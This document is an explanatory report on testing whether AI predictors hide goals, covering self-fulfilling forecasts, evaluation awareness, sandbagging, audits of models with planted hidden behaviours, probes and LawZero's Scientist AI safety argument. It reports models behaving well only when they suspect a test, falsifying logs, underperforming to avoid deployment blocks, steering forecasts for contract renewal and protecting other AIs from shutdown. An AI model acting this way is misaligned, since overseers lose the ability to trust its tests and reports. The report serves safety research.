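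A forecaster trained only on past winters never had the chance to improve its score by influencing the public. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes ways it might learn to do so anyway. Developers, or competition between companies, could select the versions that score best in use. The forecaster might also generalise unexpectedly and begin to steer outcomes once it can influence them.

To run the test, the agency would state in the question how the public will react and that it will publish the answer. The testers know that the honest answer is then 0.35 because they wrote the rule. They should first give the forecaster the same problem as plain arithmetic, asking for the number that equals 0.14 plus 0.6 times itself. If it can't find that number, an answer of 0.20 may only mean that it ignored the effect of publication. But if it solves the arithmetic reliably and then gives answers near 0.08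 when the agency is going to publish them, it is probably choosing them for their effects.

The testers must also make clear whether they are asking what will happen if people see the forecast or if nobody does, because an honest forecaster should answer 0.20 in the second case. Some systems are designed to always answer the second question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one, the counterfactual oracle, whose answer is occasionally erased before anyone reads it. Its designers make it give the answer that would be best in those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because what happens in the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

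The drawback of Armstrong and O'Rorke's rule is that the oracle's answer is wrong once somebody reads it. For example, the oracle correctly predicts that a company would make a profit of 100 if nobody read the prediction, but the company makes 130 after somebody reads it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer, so an answer that assumes they never see it doesn't describe their actual situation.

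### When more than one forecast would come true

Heitzig is more worried about questions with several correct answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the reply. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate once announced. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give, so a hidden goal could influence the choice, and an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes wouldn't detect it.

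The agency can set up the same situation for its forecaster. Suppose that a published forecast below 0.5 keeps people calm and makes the probability 0.15, while a forecast of 0.5 or more sends them to hospital and makes it 0.85. Forecasts of 0.15 and 0.85 would each be accurate if published, with the same average penalty of 0.42. The testers write 200 such questions, half in which the higher forecast would help the forecaster keep its contract and half in which the lower one would.

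A forecaster that always chose the lower number would favour its contract in exactly 100 cases, and one that chose at random would do so in about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A result of 130 cases would be more than four standard deviations above chance and strong evidence of steering. The testers would still have to check whether the forecaster was imitating somebody who cared about the contract.

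Swapping the favourable answer in this way resembles a mirror argument from Bengio and colleagues. They imagine a number that moves one step left or right at a time, and whose movement published forecasts influence. If left and right are equivalent in all the evidence, their definition of a predictor that is indifferent to consequences requires its forecasts to swap whenever left and right do. Such a predictor can't steer the number towards a target on one side from every starting point, but it could still steer towards the middle, because swapping left and right leaves the middle where it is.

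The agency's 200 questions would also miss a forecaster that preferred predictable weeks and didn't care about its contract. It would pass because both answers are equally predictable. Heitzig mentions that a hidden goal could arise from a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. To test for this preference, the testers could write questions where a forecast of either 0.05 or 0.40 would come true, with average penalties of 0.20 and 0.67 respectively. They would pair these with questions where the choice is between 0.95 and 0.60, so that a preference for low numbers couldn't explain the result. They would also need versions where nobody reads the forecast, to check whether the forecaster is just overconfident.

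A system could pass or fail these tests because of its scaffold. In Bengio and colleagues' proposed design, the predictor estimates what would follow from issuing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if issued, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. The whole system would then favour safer outcomes by design, so testers would have to examine the predictor's estimates before the scaffold chooses.

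Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. In the flu example with a single self-consistent forecast, the rule starts from 0.20, the probability when there is no forecast. Publishing 0.20 would raise the probability to 0.26, publishing 0.26 would raise it to about 0.30, and the series settles at 0.35. The oracle would report "0.20 to 0.35", provided that people don't react more strongly to a range than to any of the numbers in it. The system then can't favour one outcome when it selects the final answer, but a goal could still distort its estimates of how people would react.

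Searches of the research literature found no public test of self-fulfilling forecasts on a system that its developers present as non-agentic. Failing such a test would refute claim (a) if the agency already publishes its forecasts, claim (b) if the envelope allows publication, and claim (c) if neither the prompt nor the scaffold could explain the failure. Passing would support claims (a) and (b) for questions like those in the test, but claim (c) also covers goals unrelated to contracts or predictability.

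Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that indifference to consequences is hard to certify from a predictor's outputs. To look for evidence against their own safety argument, they suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but they accept that finding none would not prove it. If 20 independently trained copies of the forecaster all passed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the proportion that would fail would still be about 14%.

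## Can a passed test be trusted if the system may recognise it?

Suppose the health agency gives a copy of its flu forecaster an email account, tells it that a contract review is under way, and sees no goal-seeking in 400 runs. A forecaster without goals would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to keep its contract, suspected a test because the officials' emails were unusually tidy, and worked out that behaving well would keep it in use.

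Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Systems with and without goals can both have it, but a goal-directed system also has a reason to use it to pass. A pass is therefore least reliable when the safety claim is false. This problem mainly affects claim (b), about the deployed system in a named envelope, and claim (c), that the model has no latent goals, because developers need tests to support them. Claim (a), about present use, rests largely on logs.

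### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose an assessor starts with a 0.5 probability that a system is non-agentic, and that non-agentic systems pass the test 98% of the time. Agentic systems also pass 98% of the time if they recognise the test, but only 10% of the time if they don't. If half of the agentic systems recognise it, agentic systems pass 54% of the time overall. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.54), or about 0.64, that a system that passed is non-agentic.

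| Agentic systems that recognise the test | Agentic systems that pass | Probability of "non-agentic" after a pass | Probability of "agentic" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Half | 54% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Nine in ten | 89% | 0.52 | 0.84 |

If nine in ten systems recognise the test, a pass raises the assessor's probability that a system is non-agentic only from 0.50 to 0.52. A failure is still strong evidence that the system has a goal, so a recognisable test is worth running.

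More tests help much less if a system that recognises one test tends to recognise them all. If an agentic system has an even chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, ten passes in a row raise the probability that the system is non-agentic to 0.997. But if half of agentic systems recognise every test and the other half recognise none, ten passes raise it only to 0.67, and further passes add almost nothing. The second case is more realistic if the tests have something in common, such as the same author or the same fictional company. In that case, ten tests built in different ways provide more evidence than a thousand variations on one test.

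### How often do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or an assessment. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall.

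The share of tests that a model would recognise depends not only on these percentages but also on how readily it treats a conversation as a test. If the scores for tests and real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model at 89% could catch about 67% of tests while mistaking 10% of real conversations for tests. A goal-directed model might be more cautious. If it behaved well in half of its real conversations, in case they were tests, it could catch about 96% of the actual tests. A pass would then leave the assessor in the earlier example at 0.51. The model would give up half of its opportunities to pursue its goal, which a patient system might accept.

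Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The real conversations they used also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. In a separate experiment, differences between the models that had written the real conversations explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge found the same Claude model's conversations the most natural. Some apparent test recognition may therefore be a reaction to writing style.

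A high score at sorting transcripts isn't evidence of a goal either, because sorting them is a prediction task, and a system with no goals could be excellent at it.

Another way to measure awareness is to count how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains that this stage trained the model's capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment tests.

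The rise in evaluation awareness may be hard to prevent. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run from work that his organisation, Apollo Research, did with OpenAI. The researchers had removed every example that showed awareness, but awareness increased anyway. Hobbhahn expects the same result for any developer who uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A forecaster trained only to predict might not develop this awareness, but these experiments didn't include one.

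In 2026, some new models mentioned alignment tests more often than earlier ones, while others did so less. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned them in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, mentioned them much more often than Sol. Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment, Transformer reports. Anthropic also reported more of these remarks from Claude Opus 4.8 than from its recent predecessors, although one of Anthropic's measures showed the opposite, according to *Claude Opus 4.8* by the blogger thezvi.

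A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret, because the model may still notice the test without writing that down. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 55% to 3%, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

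### Does recognition change what models do?

The Bayes calculation assumes that agentic systems act on what they recognise. Apollo and OpenAI tested this by editing o3's chain of thought. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn points out that the effect was clear but far from complete, perhaps because deleting a remark doesn't remove whatever produced it.

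When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers the innocent explanation that noticing something artificial about a request may also help the model spot misuse in real conversations.

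Other results are less worrying. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found no significant correlation between awareness of being tested and covert actions within most individual test scenarios. The overall correlation arose because some scenarios produced more of one and less of the other. Although o3 increasingly reasoned about oversight during training, its rate of misbehaviour in many tests stayed about the same or rose. Awareness makes a pass weaker evidence, but nobody can yet say by how much for a particular model.

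A model's beliefs about monitoring could also undermine the logs behind claim (a). OpenAI warns that a model may behave well only where it thinks it is being watched, and that it might, for example, infer that its actions are less likely to be logged in a setting with sensitive data. If the forecaster behaved well because it expected analysts to check its answers, the agency's log would stay clean for as long as the forecaster expected checks.

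The forecaster's narrow job makes tests somewhat easier to disguise. Its real inputs are short questions about hospital figures, so a tester can copy one from last winter's log, add a sentence about a contract review, and send it through the usual web form on an ordinary day. The agency can also mix such questions with real ones and ask a copy of the forecaster to tell them apart. If the copy tries its best but does no better than chance, the forecaster probably isn't passing because it recognises the tests.

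A realistic test is much harder to build if it gives the forecaster an email account or leaves it unattended for a week, because neither has happened in real use and there is nothing to copy. The further a test departs from deployment, the more it could reveal about claims (b) and (c), but the easier it usually is to recognise. Testing therefore works best for small steps beyond present use. An agency that wants to add email could first let the forecaster draft messages for staff to send, then base the next test on those drafts.

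### Failing on purpose

A system can also mislead testers by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers might ask the forecaster for a persuasive email to check that it can write one. If it writes a clumsy one on purpose, they will wrongly conclude that it stayed silent earlier because it lacked the skill. Outside reviewers have objected to Google DeepMind's published inability argument because a system could sandbag in this way.

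OpenAI and Apollo gave o3 a quiz and let it learn that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model misbehaved in 1.7% of samples at the end of its capabilities training, and the released model misbehaved in 10.8%. In a matched version of the quiz, scoring *below* the threshold blocked deployment. Over the capabilities training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where a low score would help it. This kind of sensitivity to consequences would count against claim (b) if the envelope let users tell the system what its scores would lead to.

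Newer models can hide their underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The researchers supplied that goal, so the result is evidence of Astra's ability, not of what it would do unprompted. OpenAI also warns in the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

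In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging. One team made five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

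The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. In the end, the auditors classified two out of five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The agency could use the same technique by training a copy of the forecaster on a few good persuasive emails before measuring its skill. This would give a better estimate of what the forecaster can do, but the training might also give the copy the goal of persuading people, so testers shouldn't use it to look for goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that passwords may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that serves a model's own purposes. Their sandbaggers did badly because they were trained to, which alone doesn't make them goal-directed by this report's definition.

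### Looking for goals inside a model

If a system can fake its behaviour, an assessor may want to examine what produces that behaviour. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it runs. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information, such as whether a sentence is true.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt to detect goal-directedness this way. Xu and Rivera compared different ways of producing a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The simplest is to choose a policy at random. Another is to assign random rewards to situations and choose a policy that collects nearly as much reward as possible. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that the second process would produce it, divided by the probability that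 the first would. They trained a classifier to estimate this ratio. If the two processes are equally common and the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from the second, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The classifier worked on 10,000 tiny simulated worlds, each with ten situations and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, which more goal-directed policies did less often.

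To apply the idea to language models, Xu and Rivera used training on few tokens (words or parts of words) as the counterpart to rare rewards, which require planning ahead to collect. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems, some on every token in each solution and others on a single random token. Using the copies' activations, a classifier could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of maths problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens in between.

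Xu and Rivera's experiment showed that activations contain traces of how a model was trained, though they called their results preliminary. Detecting these traces is far from detecting goals, because a model that learned from one token per solution isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that learned from all of them. A developer couldn't use such a classifier to support claim (c) without first showing that it responds to goals.

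*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) looked for something closer to a goal. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid with walls to reach a target square. Besides testing its behaviour, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the agent's and target's positions were off by no more than two squares on average.

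About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe decoded, so many of the agent's errors may have come from a faulty map rather than the lack of a goal. Just after the agent finished reasoning, another probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That probe predicted five moves in a row correctly at most 7% of the time, though guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time.

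But reading information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the target stood elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the agent's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once and at particular positions, so the causal link between the decoded map and the agent's moves remains unproven.

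The prompt had also told the agent where to go, so the researchers knew which goal to look for and could train their probes on thousands of labelled examples. An assessor could do the same for a goal written into the forecaster's instructions, which is relevant to claim (b). For claim (c), the assessor would be looking for a goal nobody has identified and would have no examples to train on.

### Auditing models with planted goals

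Researchers can test how well auditors detect unknown goals by giving them models with goals that someone else has planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble goals, such as making the user emotionally attached or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as flattery. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

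The auditor was another language model, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor always had a chat window, and in most conditions one other tool. The last column below is a separate calculation, which assumes that half of all models have a hidden behaviour, that auditors miss it as often as in this study, and that they never report one in a model that has none.

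| Audit | Success rate | Probability that a model is clean if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, all models | 58% | 0.70 |
| Chat window only, all models | 36% | 0.61 |
| Average over tools, easiest models | 51% | 0.67 |
| Average over tools, hardest models | 22% | 0.56 |

The best tool fed the model many fragments of plain text, without the usual chat format, and let it continue them, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One such tool, meant to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads.

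Human auditors have done better in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system.

These figures don't transfer directly to the forecaster. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, because narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. But a model with an accidental goal may not have been trained against confessing it. A more basic limitation is that every model in the study had something to find, and the auditor only had to work out what it was. The study therefore can't show how often an auditor would accuse a clean model, and the sandbagging game suggests that auditors may do so often. A developer who cites a clean audit should first test the same auditors on unlabelled copies of the forecaster, as in the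 behavioural tests, including some clean ones.

### Why a clean scan doesn't show that there is no goal

Showing that a model represents no goals is harder than showing that it represents one, because an assessor must rule out every goal in every form it could take rather than find one convincing example. A probe that finds nothing may just be the wrong probe. In the grid study, for example, a simple linear probe correctly identified 39% of the squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a slightly more complex probe reading the same activations identified 76%. An assessor with only the linear probe would have greatly underestimated what the agent knew about its surroundings. The accuracy of the decoded maps also depended on timing, falling from 75% to 60% once the agent had finished reasoning.

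Like the logs, a scan taken while the forecaster answers ordinary flu questions could miss a goal that becomes active only when renewal is in doubt. Scanning during a simulated review would be better, but the forecaster might still recognise the review as a test.

Probes are also likely to find goals in a predictor that has none of its own, because predicting people well requires keeping track of what they want. To forecast admissions, for example, the model may need to allow for patients who want to be home for the holidays and managers who want to keep beds free. In Dennett's chess example, the easiest way by far to predict a move is to assume that the opponent wants to win. A neural network of limited size would benefit from learning the same shortcut. Predicting people without it would take something like Block's lookup table, which is too large to build.

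A model that predicts the written record of a chess match has to represent both players' wish to win, but it can't be pursuing both goals. Similarly, a language model that normally plays an assistant can also write the user's side of the conversation, and one of the tools in *AuditBench* relied on this. One model had a hidden habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It had learned to portray those researchers as well as the assistant, so when the auditors had it write the users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the habit.

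A representation of "the contract should continue" inside the forecaster might therefore be the forecaster's own goal or part of its picture of a sales manager. An assessor could suppress the representation and see which answers change. If it belongs to the picture of the manager, the forecaster should get worse at predicting what managers will do, while its flu forecasts stay at 0.20 with or without a contract review. If the forecaster is pursuing renewal, and had been lowering its forecast to 0.14 during reviews, suppression should bring the forecast back towards 0.20. As in the behavioural tests, the assessor needs a matched control, in this case suppressing unrelated patterns of the same size. This is difficult in practice, as the failed single-layer replacements in the grid study show.

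A clean scan is weaker evidence that a system is non-agentic if the scan also flags many non-agentic systems. In the worst case from the earlier calculation, nine in ten agentic systems recognise the test, and a pass leaves the probability of "non-agentic" at 0.52. Suppose a scan flags 60% of agentic systems and, because predictors represent other people's goals, 20% of non-agentic ones. If the scan's mistakes are unrelated to whether a system recognises tests, a clean result raises the probability to 0.69. Under the same assumptions, but with half of non-agentic systems flagged, a clean result raises it only to 0.58.

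## Can the design and training of a system show that it has no goals?

No finite set of tests can show that a model has no latent goals (claim (c)), and a scan of its internals can miss a goal or wrongly attribute someone else's goal to the model. A developer could instead argue from the model's design and training. If training never favoured a model for the effects of its answers, there may be little reason to expect it to choose answers for their effects.

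LawZero has made the most detailed argument of this kind, for a predictor it calls the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced in July 2026. The paper states requirements that a real system would have to meet and leaves some components, such as the program that prepares the training data, to be designed later.

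### Training a model to explain people

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that today's models can pick up unwanted goals in two stages of training. They first learn to continue human text, so they may absorb human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for pleasing people or completing tasks, which may teach them to cheat or to seek things that help with almost any task. He thinks the first stage matters because models have acted to protect other AI systems from shutdown, and reward-seeking alone doesn't easily explain that.

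The Scientist AI is meant to avoid the first problem by labelling its training data. A record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only who said something and when. A hospital's count of 412 flu admissions would be a factual observation. If a health official predicted a mild winter, the record would be "the official said on 3 November that the winter would be mild".

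The model then has to explain why the official said this. It must always consider the possibility that the claim is true, so it has to assign a probability to "the winter will be mild" even if no record states this as a fact. Another explanation might be that the official wanted to avoid a panic. The model would then infer that the official had this wish, and training would not reward the model for talking as the official does. The health agency could later ask the model whether the winter will be mild, instead of asking what an official would say.

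The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs (the prior) and all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this probability regardless of the consequences of its answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, so a neural network approximates it. The training loss, a measure of the network's error, is zero only if the network matches the posterior on every question.

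It is not yet known whether a network would learn the difference between "someone said X" and "X" on subjects where its training data contains almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise to test. For example, testers could change only the label on a statement, or check that the model's answer stays the same when they paraphrase or translate the question.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

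Consequence-invariant training never selects a model for the real-world effects of its outputs, whether actual, predicted or desired. This rule also applies when engineers choose between saved versions of a model. The developer of the flu forecaster could train three versions and keep the one that best fit data from past winters, but it could not deploy all three and keep the most accurate one, because that version's forecasts might have been accurate because they influenced admissions. Building next year's model from the version that kept the most customers would also break the rule.

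The developer could still add last winter's admissions to the data for a new model, even if the old model's forecasts had affected them. Bengio and colleagues allow this because the old model's training gave it no reward for influencing later data.

Consequence invariance also has a mathematical definition. It uses relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past and all the prior's probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if these relabellings don't change its answers, and a training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The exact posterior provably has this property. A training process that rewarded one outcome over an equally probable one would not, because swapping the two outcomes would change the reward.

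Their example is the number from the earlier discussion of self-fulfilling forecasts, which moves one step left or right. If the published probability of a move to the right is between one quarter and three quarters, it comes true. A predictor could therefore steer the number while remaining accurate. But if left and right are equivalent, a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 0.7 at position 3 must give 0.3 at position −3. Steering towards position 5 would require more than 0.5 at both positions, so this predictor can't steer the number there.

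The rule doesn't prevent steering towards the middle. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the model's questions can express them. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. For the forecaster, it is hard to think of a relabelling that swaps "contract renewed" with "contract cancelled" and preserves every other probability, since budgets and staffing depend on which one happens. The symmetry might therefore place no limit on a preference for renewal.

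The mathematical requirement applies to the training process, because a network that starts with random weights will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Even if training satisfies the requirement perfectly, the finished model may keep some of those errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open exactly how the requirement relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### A guardrail that does consider consequences

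The predictor's scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause a named harm. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of the harm with and without the release. It then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the named harm is that hospitals run out of beds. The predictor gives this a 1% chance if the agency withholds a forecast and a 1.5% chance if it publishes the forecast. Publishing would raise the log-odds by about 0.41, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the forecast.

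The guardrail selects which outputs to release based on their effects, so the deployed system is goal-directed in that respect. Evidence about the predictor's design therefore mainly supports claim (c). The developer would also have to examine the scaffold to support claim (b), which is about the deployed system in a named envelope.

A guardrail that checks answers one at a time can let risk build up. If 50 forecasts each added 0.09 to the log-odds of harm, a 1% chance of harm would become about 48%, even though every forecast had passed the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the exact posterior behind this guardrail would keep the total added risk below a set limit. A developer would have to check this assumption for each harm and each deployment.

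### The safety argument and Theorem 5.26

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that had the goal of causing harm would have to understate the harm to get past the guardrail.

1. A serious harm, such as escaping human oversight, requires many false reassurances that fit together across questions and users.
2. Predictors that make this pattern of errors are very rare, even among predictors with the same training loss.
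3. Training does not favour them, because it never rewards a predictor for bringing about the harm.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the second step with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a player must find 100 such moves in a row, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200.

To turn these steps into a theorem, Bengio and colleagues treat training as a random draw from many possible predictors, since the initial weights and the order of the data are partly random. They sort the predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with similar training loss. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training:

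probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

Suppose that before training, at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and that training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000. Then after training, at most one in a million predictors in each band is dangerous. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each, so it is also at most one in a million.

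That is the whole proof, so the theorem is useful only to the extent that its two numbers are small. In this example, if training multiplied the dangerous fraction by a billion, the theorem would establish only that the probability is at most 1.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't need *C*_bad. They expect the predictor to approach the posterior with enough computation, and the system is then safe if the posterior behind the guardrail is safe. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before that point, which are the only ones a developer could deploy.

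Even with small numbers, the theorem would not quite establish claim (c), because it limits the chance of a named harm, not of a goal. It also uses the posterior to judge harm, so it may not count a hazard that there is no sign of in the data. And a model could have a modest goal without being dangerous in this sense. For example, the flu forecaster might improve its chances of renewal by reporting 0.14 just once, during a contract review, when the data support 0.20. The argument from many coordinated errors gives no protection against a single error like this.

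### Could one cause produce all the errors?

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors might be. They suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require 100 false judgements of safety per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

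They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the result is tiny only if the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned to treat "severe harm" as "harm that a reviewer would notice". That one mistake might cause all 10,000 errors. The fraction of dangerous predictors would then be at least one in a million. If training could multiply that fraction by 1,000, the theorem's limit would be no lower than one in a thousand.

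Many errors in a neural network are quite likely to share one cause, because the same weights produce every answer. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The Go example has the same weakness, because a player who understands the game finds all 100 good moves through the same skill.

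An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. The simplest version assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. If 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm, they account for 1% of the total squared error on average. The appendix's formula gives a probability below 10^−849 that they account for 2% or more.

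Now suppose the shared weights allow the errors to vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which concerns the harm. The average share is still 1%, but the formula's upper limit on the chance of 2% or more is now 0.82, which offers little reassurance. The extremely small probabilities depend on the errors having many independent ways to vary, and nobody knows how many there are in a real network.

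Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They warn that harmful errors could be much less rare if they lie along directions in which many predictors have similar loss, and their general result assumes that this doesn't happen. They also argue that a systematic misreading of "harm" would tend to conflict with paraphrases and related statements, and that training would penalise these conflicts. This is a reason to expect such misreadings to be uncommon, but it doesn't support a figure anywhere near 10^−20,000.

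### Goal-seekers that emerge during training

An inner optimiser is a process inside a trained model that searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from what training rewarded. A model trained to forecast might develop one because planning helps it predict people who plan. The worry is that this process could acquire its own goal and forecast accurately only while accuracy served that goal.

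Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimiser would still need the rare pattern of false reassurances to cause the harm, and training would still not directly favour it. But this reply assumes the two premises already in question. An inner optimiser is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, and training might favour it if planning makes predictions more accurate.

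They also reply that such errors would increase the training loss, but the increase could be very small. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.1 and the predictor reports 0.001. Under ordinary logarithmic loss, this adds about 0.37 to the loss on that question. If the predictor did this on 10,000 questions out of ten billion, its average loss would rise by less than one millionth. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which would help if the errors affected a large share of those questions. They accept that more localised errors remain possible, and rely on the claim that few combinations of them would serve the same harmful plan.

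A model may also have learned something that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of getting it to answer truthfully "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Scientist AI can state the hypotheses behind an answer in ordinary language, and the predictor gives each one a probability. If the flu forecaster lowered an estimate because the official dislikes bad news, either that reason should appear among its stated hypotheses or those hypotheses should fail to support the estimate.

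Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might contain knowledge that it can't put into words. Bengio argues that a system can be safe without expressing that knowledge. He says a well-trained predictor may answer "unknown" even when the network contains the answer, but a confident "true" or "false" can be trusted, and a guardrail can block any action whose safety is uncertain. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said the meaning of the hypotheses might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out. If "harm" came to mean "noticeable harm", the predictor could confidently deny that a hidden harm would occur, and its answer would be correct under the changed meaning.

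### Looking for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *R*_shell nor *C*_bad can be computed directly in practice. An auditor can't easily certify from a system's outside behaviour that it meets the training requirement either, but could at least inspect the training code for rewards that depend on consequences. Bengio and colleagues also believe it should be possible to design a training objective that is consequence-invariant by definition.

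Their proposed test of whether dangerous predictors are rare is to train many predictors from different random weights and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. They would concentrate on the ranges of loss where training usually ends. Finding none would be weak evidence that dangerous predictors are rare unless the search were enormous. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million are dangerous would take about three million independently trained predictors and a test that never missed a dangerous one. That might be possible for tiny models, but not for large ones. A much smaller study could still show that dangerous predictors are not vanishingly rare in the setting it examined, for example by finding five among 1,000 small predictors.

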